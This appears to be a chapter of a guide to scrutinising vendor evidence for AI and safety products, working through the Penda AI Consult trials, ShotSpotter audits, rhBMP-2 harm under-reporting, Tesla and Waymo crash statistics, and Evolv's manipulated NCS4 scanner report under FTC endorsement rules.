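OpenAI's 2025 study with Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic network, was also a partner study, but its design was much stronger. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult, while their colleagues worked without it. The two groups were in the same buildings in the same weeks, so a mild flu season or a good branch manager would have helped both. This protects against crediting the software with a change that would have happened anyway.

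OpenAI and Penda also included every Penda clinic in Nairobi County. They left out one clinic in another county because they had sought approval only for Nairobi. OpenAI therefore could not pick the clinics with the best results. Korom and colleagues started with 87,931 visits and list the exclusions that left 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without it. These add up to 39,579, which is 270 fewer than the total in the abstract. A reader can spot this small discrepancy only because the paper gives the full counts.

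A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the clinicians' notes to rate 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors, which meant they avoided a treatment error in about one of every 14 visits. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests and 16% fewer in diagnosis.

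OpenAI also selected the raters, but they did not know which group a visit came from, so choosing lenient raters could not easily have biased the comparison. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, though random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

The choice of measure leaves more room for doubt. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the writing rather than the care. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% instead of 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model also assessed the notes during the visit, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model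 would rate well.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group, which is too few to compare the groups' safety. One patient died in each group. In the AI group, it was the infant whose clinician may not have seen the tool's red alerts. In the other group, it was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult was running silently in the background and had flagged that this patient's heart and lungs needed closer examination. In three other cases in the AI group, including one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the tool failed to suggest a safer course.

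OpenAI chose a partner, Penda, that had used decision-support software for years and had helped to develop AI Consult, and the study's design could not correct for that choice. The study gives good evidence about what happened at Penda, but little about what would happen at a clinic that buys a similar tool and gets no coaching.

### The later trial at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues ran a Gates-funded trial of AI Consult from April to July 2025 that avoided some of these ties. OpenAI had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda, so they have an interest in the success of the company that deployed the tool. They had also led the earlier study with OpenAI.

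The trial again assigned clinicians at random, at all 16 Penda clinics, but its main measure was patient outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect. A vendor could quote the adjusted figure and a critic the raw ones, and both would be accurate. The trial's protocol guards against this selective quoting because it is public and sets out the main outcome and the analysis plan.

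The trial supports the partner study's main finding, since physicians again rated notes more highly when clinicians had used the tool. Neither study found a clear benefit to patient outcomes. The trial also included a more thorough search for bad advice, in which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

A single anecdote can easily outweigh such figures. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at one of the same clinics, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A vendor could build a truthful and moving case study on this one visit, but the trial of more than 9,000 patients suggests that the tool prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, if it prevents any.

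### Hospitals that own part of the vendor

Some hospitals own part of the company that makes a product they use, which gives them a larger interest in its success than a customer would normally have. Becker's Hospital Review has described health systems, including Northwell and UPMC, that invest in digital health start-ups, and reports that a growing number run separate subsidiaries to do so. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, the lawyers Metnick and Rozier-Byrd discuss how hospitals whose data and staff improve an AI tool could share in its value.

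An equity stake can create a stronger conflict of interest than a one-off payment. Suppose a hospital owns 2% of a start-up worth $300 million and publishes a favourable study of its software. If the study helps to double the start-up's value, the hospital gains $6 million on paper. But the hospital has to deal with the software's mistakes, and as an investor it may get access to error logs that ordinary customers never see.

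These sources show that hospitals invest in such companies, but not that any hospital softened a safety assessment to protect its stake. The possibility is still worth checking, including when a company grew out of a university hospital. For example, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that Bayesian Health, which originated at Johns Hopkins, has received FDA clearance for a sepsis tool. Someone reading a Johns Hopkins study of that tool should check its disclosures for shares or royalties held by the institution as well as by the authors.

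### What to ask the vendor

The table applies six checks to the results Epic cited in its 2021 reply and to OpenAI's study with Penda.

| Ask for | Prisma and Yale, as Epic cited them | OpenAI's study with Penda |
|---|---|---|
| The full customer list | Two named, out of 170 | All of Penda's Nairobi clinics, but only one network |
| Customers or users who dropped out | Not given | Some clinicians left before the start, and the analysis omits them |
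| Start and end dates, and who chose them | Not given | Given, including a weaker first month |
| A comparison group | Not given | Colleagues at the same clinics, assigned at random |
| Who could approve or change the text | Not given | OpenAI employees were among the authors |
| Results from sites not named | Not given; outside studies later found a pooled AUC of 0.65 | Error rates varied between clinics; no results from other networks |

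The customer list should include everyone who has ever installed the product, with the date and version of each installation. A list of current customers leaves out those who stopped using the product, who are the most likely to have had problems. STAT reports that Epic's original model sent so many alerts that some hospitals turned them off. A survey of the hospitals that kept them on would have missed the strongest complaints.

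If the vendor says its customers' names are confidential, it can still provide results without them. A table with one row per site, listing the number of uses, the dates and the result on the same measure, would show whether the published sites are typical. The buyer should also ask how the vendor counted errors at each site, since the results are hard to compare if the method varied.

Dates are easiest to check against a document the vendor did not write, such as a hospital's announcement of the purchase or the minutes of a public board. If the software went live in January and the case study starts in June, the buyer should ask for data from the first five months. There may be a good reason to leave those months out, such as staff training, but a new customer will go through them too.

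The buyer should ask the featured customer whether the vendor could change or reject the text, and whether the customer could have published a bad result. If the customer could not, the case study would have appeared only if the result was good. Silence from the sites the vendor did not name is also weak evidence of safety, since a gag clause may prevent them from describing their problems.

The buyer can then choose whom to call. Three customers picked at random from the full list will usually tell the buyer more than three the vendor recommends, even if they are less enthusiastic. If the vendor refuses to share the list but says how many customers it has, a buyer who knows roughly how much results vary from site to site can still estimate how good the best three would look by luck alone.

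## Checking how errors and harms were counted

A buyer who obtains results from every site still has to find out how the sites counted errors. An error is counted only if someone notices and reports it, and someone else decides what to divide the count by.

Suppose a vendor's software sends out 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are false. The recipients are busy, so they report only 5% of the false alerts, or 15, to the vendor. The vendor treats every alert without a complaint as correct and announces an accuracy of 98.5%, when the true figure is 70%. An auditor who compared the announcement with the vendor's complaint file would find no mistake. If customers became more diligent and reported half of the false alerts, the measured accuracy would drop to 85%, although the software had not changed.

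### ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter uses outdoor microphones to listen for gunfire in more than 170 towns and cities. Software discards most sounds, and employees of the maker, SoundThinking, listen to the rest and usually decide within a minute whether to alert the police.

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy and paid the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to check the claim. The firm's *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed it, reporting 97.63% accuracy for 2022 and a false-alert rate of 0.36%. Police forces had reported errors to SoundThinking, the company had reviewed each report and decided whether an error had occurred, and the auditors counted the results. An alert that nobody reported as an error therefore counted as correct.

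Some police forces rarely report errors, so Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) recalculated accuracy without the 5% or 10% of clients that reported least. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The clients that reported least therefore had little effect on the average, but the test cannot show whether the remaining clients reported most of their errors. If every customer in the invented example reported exactly 5% of false alerts, the test would not detect the missing reports.

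The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, used police records to examine what officers found when they responded to gunshot alerts. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), classed 47 as unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

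Both audits can be arithmetically right, because one divided reported errors by alerts and the other divided confirmed shootings by alerts. Most alerts were neither reported as errors nor confirmed as shootings. Edgeworth's method counts these alerts as successes, while a reader who takes 13% as the accuracy rate counts them as failures.

An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real shooting. Police count a shooting as confirmed if they find evidence such as a shell casing, a victim, a witness or a video, or if someone calls 911. SoundThinking (2024) replied to the comptroller that revolvers keep their casings, people who fire from a car may drive away with theirs, and witnesses often refuse to talk. It cited a police estimate that 75% to 80% of shots fired in New York never lead to a 911 call. It also supplied recordings of unconfirmed incidents that it said anyone could recognise as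 gunfire. Because SoundThinking chose these recordings, they can show that some unconfirmed alerts were real, but not how many.

From the New York figures alone, the share of the 940 alerts that were real could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was gunfire. An independent test could narrow this range by mixing a random sample of the unconfirmed recordings with known gunshots and fireworks, and asking experts with no tie to the company to sort them.

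The unfounded alerts are harder to reconcile with Edgeworth's figures, because the police concluded that there had been no shooting. The 5% share of unfounded alerts was about 14 times the 0.36% false-alert rate in the vendor's audit. Judging by that one month, New York had about 4% of all ShotSpotter alerts. At 47 unfounded alerts a month, the city would produce about 560 a year, while a rate of 0.36% implies fewer than 1,000 a year for all customers together. June may have more false alerts than other months, since people set off fireworks before the Fourth of July. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that many false alerts never reached the company's error file, or that the company did not accept them as errors.

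The New York contract contained a third measure. It required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered, and the parties calculated this as follows:

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts missed shootings as errors but not false alerts, which raise the score. In January 2022 ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, which gave a score of 84%. If it had also sent 100 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 91% and met the 90% target. SoundThinking owed the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for a borough that fell short in two months of a quarter, but nothing for false alerts. The contract therefore gave it a reason to send doubtful alerts, though there is no evidence that it did so to raise its score. In its reply, SoundThinking called the target an "accuracy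 rate", a phrase most readers would take to cover false alerts as well.

The police department also rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance. It told the auditors that later investigation might confirm more of the alerts, but it did not track whether this happened. It also argued that ShotSpotter brings officers to the scene sooner. The New York City Comptroller found that in June 2023 officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police answered that the real advantage is larger, because people hesitate before they call. A faster response helps if someone has been shot, but it does not measure how many alerts are false. The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they did not confirm.

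A police force considering a gunshot detection system should ask for both the share of real shootings that it detects and the share of its alerts that correspond to real shootings, because a vendor can raise either figure by letting the other fall.

### What a count of zero can rule out

Safety reports often give a count of zero, such as "no patient harmed in 300 uses". The rule of three, which the first section used for Penda's 99 cases, estimates how high the rate of harm could still be. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention rules out any rate that would produce a zero less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so the limit for 300 uses is about 1%. A system that harmed one patient in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of harming none in 300 uses.

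The calculation assumes that someone would have recorded every harm. If staff report only one harm in ten, 300 uses without a report are as informative as 30 closely watched uses without a harm, and the limit rises to about 10%. At the 94% under-reporting rate mentioned earlier for drug reactions, it would be about 17%.

The same method works for small counts. One reported harm gives a limit of about 4.7/*n*, and two give about 6.3/*n*, again before any correction for under-reporting. The share of harms that staff report is usually unknown, but a buyer can estimate it by having someone check a sample of cases in full and count how many of the harms found had been reported by staff. If the check finds eight harms and staff had reported two of them, the reporting share is about a quarter, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only eight harms.

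### The bone-growth product rhBMP-2

A count of zero harms can be badly wrong even in a large set of controlled trials. Surgeons use rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow, to fuse bones in the spine without taking a bone graft from the patient's hip. The American company Medtronic sold it as Infuse and sponsored the early trials.

In a 2011 review in *The Spine Journal*, Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner examined 13 industry-sponsored publications on the product, covering 780 patients who had received rhBMP-2. None of the publications attributed any adverse events to it. By the rule of three, 780 patients without an event would put the true rate below 0.4%. Carragee and colleagues compared the articles with documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and with later studies. They found adverse events that the articles had left out, and estimated that 10% to 50% of patients had complications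 associated with the protein, depending on where in the spine the surgeon used it. The complications included dangerous swelling in the neck, bone growth in the wrong place and a form of male infertility.

Chance cannot explain such a difference. If the true rate were 10%, the probability of no event in 780 patients would be far below one in a billion. The difference must come from what the researchers recorded, what they attributed to the product and what they published. Bias can easily affect attribution, because a patient who has just had spinal surgery may have pain or swelling for many reasons. It is safer to count every complication in both groups of a trial, whatever its apparent cause, and compare the totals.

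The estimate of 10% to 50% had its own weakness, because it drew partly on later studies that had not randomly assigned patients. Medtronic then agreed to give Yale University its data on individual patients and paid for an independent reanalysis. Yale chose two teams, one at the University of York and one at Oregon Health & Science University, which worked separately and published their results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2013.

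Neither team found that rhBMP-2 had a clinically important advantage over a bone graft. The York team found that bones fused more often with the protein than with a graft, but patients' pain and disability improved only slightly more. Pain soon after surgery was also more common with the protein. Both teams saw more cancers among patients who had received it, but the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion. The Oregon team concluded that the early articles had misrepresented benefits and harms, partly by reporting selectively and under-reporting adverse events.

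The reanalysis supports the charge of under-reporting but does not establish how many patients the product harmed. It was possible only because Medtronic handed over the individual patient records. A reader who had only the 13 publications could have checked every calculation in them and still counted no harms from the product.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD) depended heavily on which crashes were compared. In July 2025 its finance chief said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) asked traffic-safety researchers to examine this claim. Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar device deployed, but the federal figures it used for other cars covered crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them less severe. When a former government statistician used only airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell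 from about ten times to about three. He warned that this did not show FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws.

In June 2026 the US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to examine Tesla's claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lists four problems:

- Tesla compares airbag crashes with towed-vehicle crashes.
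- It compares fairly new Teslas with an average American car, which is about 12.8 years old and lacks many modern safety features.
- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the feature was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds for its crash reports.
- It relies on data that the car transmits, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the equipment.

The letter takes the first three from the Reuters investigation and the fourth mainly from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, so it does not confirm them independently. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data.

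Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it explains its method on its website. It says it chose the towed-vehicle data because they were the government data closest to its own definition of a major collision. It accepts that limitations in its estimate of the US average could bias the figure in either direction. Its main argument is that the fairest comparison is between Teslas using FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves, because the same equipment records both.

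This is a good argument, and it removes the mismatch between airbags and tow trucks, but it produces a much smaller advantage than tenfold. Tesla's *Article 39*, a file of evidence for European regulators, reports crashes and miles driven in North America from January to October 2025. Teslas using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles. The table uses the file's counts to show how many times higher the crash rate was for Teslas that people drove themselves.

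| Comparison group | All miles together | Same mix of roads as FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Early Teslas without active safety features | 5.9 times | 4.8 times |
| Teslas with active safety features | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |

The figures in the right-hand column are lower because drivers used FSD more on highways, where crashes are rarer. Highways accounted for 63% of the miles with FSD but only 46% of the miles in newer Teslas without it. The same 382 collisions can therefore support a claim of almost six times or two times. The figure of two is the most relevant to someone who owns a new Tesla and is deciding whether to turn FSD on. Koopman made the same comparison using figures Tesla published in November 2025 and got 1.8.

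Even the twofold difference may not be an effect of FSD. Drivers decide when to use it and may switch it off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so those harder miles are counted as driven without it. Tesla told the regulators that it could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and that its fleet figures show associations, not causes. Yet on its website it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". A driver also has to supervise FSD and sometimes prevents its crashes, so the figures measure the human and the machine together and are little evidence of how safely the car would drive alone.

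Tesla counts a crash under FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, which it says gives drivers time to notice a hazard and take over. But if FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over eight seconds before impact, the crash counts as manual driving. If a 30-second rule moved 50 crashes into the FSD group, the FSD total would rise by 13%, while the total for newer, manually driven Teslas would fall by only 0.4%. Tesla could show how much the rule matters by publishing the count both ways.

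A count of zero collisions can be limited evidence of safety, as Tesla's European tests show. Tesla reports 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries and no collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That wording leaves open whether there were collisions that Tesla blamed on something else. At the North American rate, people driving newer Teslas manually would have averaged between one and two major or minor collisions over that distance, with about a 20% chance of having none. The tests also used trained drivers.

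The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had more access than the public. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* states that its experts checked how Tesla collected its data, reviewed the statistics and carried out more than 1,000 test runs of their own. RDW compared FSD with recent Teslas without it, so older cars did not skew the comparison. It approved the system for the Netherlands but says that commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. RDW adds that customers have since driven about 24 million kilometres there with no "relevant incidents". If that means no major collisions, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, the same as the rate for FSD in North America. RDW also warns that the American and European versions are not comparable, so crash rates from one continent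 cannot simply be applied to the other. Other EU countries may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

In the United States, even complete crash reports from NHTSA could not settle the dispute, because the agency does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. The senators asked it to require this. They also objected that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes from the public as confidential business information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that identified three more deadly crashes despite the redactions. An outsider would need the missing details to find out whether a system caused a crash, because a report that it was engaged does not show that it did.

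### Waymo's published crash research

Waymo, which runs robotaxis without a human driver, publishes more that outsiders can check. Reuters reports that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads they use, compares airbag crashes with airbag crashes, and publishes its research in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo also posts its mileage online, along with a list of crashes that readers can match to its reports to NHTSA. It has claimed 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, a figure that describes the system itself because no one sits at the wheel.

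| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Totals by road type | Totals by city |
| Crashes | Totals; details withheld from public federal reports | A list that readers can match to federal reports |
| Main comparison in public claims | Average US vehicle | Human drivers in the same areas |
| Review from outside the company | RDW, with most of the data confidential | Scientific journals, with Waymo employees among the authors |

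Waymo still has a commercial interest in the results, and it employs the researchers, reports its own mileage and helps to choose the human benchmark. Its work with the reinsurer Swiss Re addresses part of this problem by using insurance claims instead of Waymo's own crash count. People who believe a Waymo car injured them or damaged their property have a financial reason to file a claim, and Waymo does not decide whether they do.

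In their first joint study, published in 2023, Swiss Re and Waymo found no injury claims in 3.8 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 1.11 claims per million miles. The rule of three puts the upper limit for Waymo at about 0.8 per million, which is below the human rate, so the zero was informative despite the modest distance. The second study, from December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26, and nine property claims where they would have had about 78. The researchers also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars and still found 90% fewer injury claims. Tesla's public comparison with the US average does not separate out newer cars.

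An outsider cannot repeat this analysis in full, because Swiss Re's records of human drivers are private. Employees of both companies wrote the studies, and an insurer that hopes to cover robotaxis has an interest in the market. Some people never make a claim after a crash, but that is also true when the driver is human. Waymo's 25.3 million miles are too few to establish whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's miles, the rule of three would put the upper 95% confidence limit at about 12 deaths per 100 million miles.

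## Judging paid tests and endorsements

Swiss Re's claims records were persuasive partly because Waymo did not control them. But a vendor can pay an outside organisation for a test or a recommendation and then advertise that organisation's name. Buyers may wrongly assume the tester was independent. The best-documented AI case involves weapons scanners at school and stadium entrances.

### Evolv and the NCS4 report

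Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express. It uses electromagnetic fields and AI to tell weapons from phones and keys, so visitors don't have to empty their pockets. In 2021 Evolv let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) test the scanner. NCS4 is part of the University of Southern Mississippi and publishes reports that help venue managers choose security products.

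The research firm IPVM, which had long criticised Evolv's marketing, obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft contract that named Evolv as "sponsor" and set a fixed price, which two people familiar with the costs estimated at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons with a list price of $10,000 each. Daniel Ward, the NCS4 director in charge of the test, had invited Evolv to sponsor a conference.

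In July 2021 NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the scoring criteria, and Evolv returned its first draft three weeks later. Ward replied in August that the list was "a bit on the short side" and suggested adding features that Evolv often showed in demonstrations. Evolv delivered the final criteria one day before the October test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio.

When NCS4 circulated a draft report in December, an Evolv executive wrote that the results appeared "lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, an Evolv employee used tracked changes in January to delete the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives. The same employee deleted the score for large knives.

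The process produced a 25-page public report and a 52-page private one, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. NCS4 published the public one in March 2022, with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. On the same day, an Evolv vice-president called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party", and the chief executive later quoted the score to investors. Neither organisation disclosed that Evolv had paid. Outsiders learned of the sponsor's role only from internal documents, as they did with Merck's ADVANTAGE trial.

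The private report, which IPVM obtained through a public records request, gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for large knives. The scanner missed them in about ten of 24 walkthroughs (42%). (IPVM puts the share of knives missed at 47%.) With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could be from about 22% to 63%. Even a 22% miss rate conflicts with the chief executive's claim in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the large tactical knives". The people who scored the test recommended "full transparency to potential customers", but the public report omitted this advice.

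### How an average hid the failure

IPVM explains in a second article that the public report gave a single average of 2.7 for eight separate weapon tests. If large knives scored 1.3, the other seven tests averaged about 2.9, so the knife result lowered the published figure by only about 0.2. A reader could not tell whether the scanner was slightly weak on every weapon or very weak on one kind.

The overall score diluted the result further, because it gave large knives no more weight than an icon that shows when a tablet has lost its connection. With 30 equally weighted criteria, for example, a scanner that scored 3 on 29 of them and zero on large knives would still average 2.9 out of 3.

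Adding easy criteria can also raise a score without any change in safety. If a scanner averages 2.7 on eight weapon tests and the tester adds eight simple features that each earn the full 3 points, the average rises to 2.85. Ward may have asked for a longer list only to make the report more complete, but the longer list would still have raised the score if the added features were easy to demonstrate.

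An overall score can help a venue manager compare convenience. To judge safety, a buyer needs the result of each test and a minimum passing result for every test that matters. The NCS4 criterion for knives set no required detection rate, so it was unclear what result would count as a failure.

IPVM reports that NCS4 tested the scanner at one of its highest sensitivity settings. US regulators later alleged that the false-alarm rate could reach 50% at higher settings. A school that chose a lower setting to avoid queues caused by false alarms would probably miss more weapons than the test did. Detection and false-alarm rates should therefore come from the same test, at the setting the buyer will use.

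### The replies from NCS4 and Evolv

NCS4 told the BBC that it "did not allow Evolv to directly edit the report" and had used tracked changes only to collect feedback. It said it changed no individual ratings and that the people who scored the test approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said it never asked for changes to the scores. IPVM found an email, sent the day before publication, in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete the score for the audible alarm.

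NCS4 kept that score, which supports its claim that it had the final say. But it removed the rating for another feature after Evolv called it "a bit low". NCS4 explained that the evaluators had not observed the feature adequately, though an earlier draft had included ratings from all three. The dispute over who controlled the document matters less than it seems, because the public version omits the knife results that Evolv's employee struck out, whoever accepted that change.

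NCS4 said in its defence that its reports record observations and are not "research output or a validation of capabilities". If so, Evolv was wrong to advertise NCS4's report as "third party validation", even if nobody had altered the text.

Evolv did not dispute the private results. It argued that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past the scanner, and it offered the private report to customers and prospective customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement. But a buyer who had seen only the public score had little reason to ask for it. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the details of which items the scanner misses, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that it often misses large knives. An attacker would learn little from that general warning, and a school needs it to decide whether to keep searching bags.

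### What US regulators alleged

On 26 November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Evolv and announced a settlement. The FTC's press release focuses on Evolv's claims that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70%. It describes the October 2022 stabbing of a student with a knife that a school's scanner had reportedly missed. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

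The press release does not mention NCS4, but one of the complaint's two counts was about the NCS4 report. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency alleged Evolv had advertised the report as independent while hiding that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. The other count concerned the scanner's effectiveness, and the agency could have brought it without the NCS4 report.

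The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the order that a judge signed on 5 December. The order forbids Evolv from making misleading claims about its products' performance or about "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv must have reliable evidence for such claims, and the order defines that evidence to include tests that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively. However, the order does not expressly require Evolv to disclose its ties to testers.

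Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them, but they could not recover what they had already paid. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but objected to this remedy, arguing that the agency had no power to rewrite contracts. Evolv did, however, agree to pay investors $15 million to settle their lawsuit over its public statements, and a court gave preliminary approval in April 2026, according to *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, a page by Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors.

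Evolv neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story* quotes Evolv's interim chief executive as saying that the agency had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness" and that the inquiry was about past marketing language. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on how well the scanner works. But the complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, which is a criticism of the product as well as the advertising.

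### The claim of UK government testing

In a press release of 20 February 2024, Evolv listed the UK's National Protective Security Authority among testers that had found its scanner "highly effective" at detecting firearms and many other weapons. The BBC found that the authority does not do this kind of testing.

Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv changed the wording after speaking with the authority. Evolv then said that an independent British company had "tested and validated" the scanner using the authority's standards. The company, Metrix NDT, confirmed that it had run tests but said it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because it does not judge the results.

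Writing a standard, running a test and judging the result are separate jobs, but Evolv originally credited a government body with all three. A buyer can check such a claim by emailing the named tester to ask what it did and whether it reached a conclusion.

### US rules on endorsements

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explains how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive practices. The guides are not law, but the agency can act against a practice that departs from them if it believes the practice breaks the law. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser.

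A material connection is a tie that could affect how much weight people give an endorsement. Money and free products count, as do family relationships and early access to a product. The tie needs clear disclosure if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. The guides give these examples:

| Arrangement | Does the guidance call for disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A drug company pays for a study that an outside organisation designs and runs | Yes |
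| An internet provider pays for a speed test and advertises that it won | Yes |
| A paper company pays a reasonable fee for an environmental seal | No, because buyers expect it |
| A doctor gets an ordinary fee for appearing in a television advertisement | No, because viewers expect it |
| The doctor owns part of the company or gets a share of sales | Yes |
| A manufacturer pays for a higher place in a ranking | Disclosure is not enough, because the ranking is still deceptive |

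The NCS4 test falls somewhere between the speed test and the environmental seal. Evolv could have argued that venue managers expect a manufacturer to pay for an evaluation, but few would expect it to help write the criteria and propose deletions, and the words "fully independent" implied that Evolv had done neither.

Under the guides, a paint maker that changes its formula must also check with a contractor who praised the old paint before using the praise again. By the same reasoning, a vendor that replaces the model behind its software should check with the hospital it quotes before repeating the quote.

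An endorser can also mislead people in good faith. In another of the guides' examples, a company shows a dermatologist a favourable study of an acne treatment and hides a larger one that found no significant benefit. If the dermatologist then calls the treatment "clinically proven", the company is liable but the dermatologist is not. A hospital executive who praises an AI system after seeing only the vendor's best results could be in the same position.

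### What the endorsement rules omit

A disclosure does not have to give the full details of a tie. Disclosing that Evolv had sponsored the NCS4 report would have revealed the money but not the deleted results. The rules also govern companies' marketing, so they do not require a vendor to publish a bad test that it never advertises.

Protection for business buyers is even weaker. The guides refer mainly to consumers, although the Evolv case shows that the FTC will act when the buyers are schools. A separate rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, lets courts impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review. But FTC staff explain that the rule's terms for testimonials do not include endorsements by businesses or other organisations. Only one provision covers such endorsements, and it applies when a company controls a supposedly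 independent reviewer.

Suppose a hospital gets a discount for recommending an AI system to other hospitals, and nobody discloses the discount. The FTC could sue the vendor for deception, but it could not seek the penalties in its rule on false testimonials. The misled hospitals could not sue under that rule because only the government can enforce it.

Enforcement is also slow. The FTC acted 32 months after NCS4 published its report, and by then many schools had bought scanners. A buyer should therefore ask about payments before signing and should not assume that a missing disclosure means there was no payment.

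### Customer quotations in product launches

AI companies often publish praise from early customers when they release a product, as OpenAI did with Boston Children's Hospital in its healthcare launch. Like partner case studies, these quotations can mislead even when the customer isn't paid, because the vendor can pick its happiest customers.

Early access can be a material connection under the guides, but readers of a launch announcement probably expect the quoted customers to have had it. They are less likely to expect a discount or an agreement to sell the product jointly. A buyer can ask the quoted customers whether they have either.

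A quotation is also more useful when it reports specific results rather than an impression. A bank's technology chief who says that a new model "feels more careful" is giving an opinion about a short trial. If the chief says instead that staff checked 2,000 answers and found 12 serious errors, the buyer can compare that error rate with others and ask how staff chose the answers.

### Paid influencers

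OpenAI also pays influencers to promote ChatGPT. 24matins' *OpenAI mise sur les influenceurs pour promouvoir ChatGPT* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm HypeAuditor showing that Instagram posts with a hashtag identifying the author as a ChatGPT partner rose from 61 in June 2026 to 122 in July and 141 in August. According to 24matins, OpenAI wants to make ChatGPT part of everyday life.

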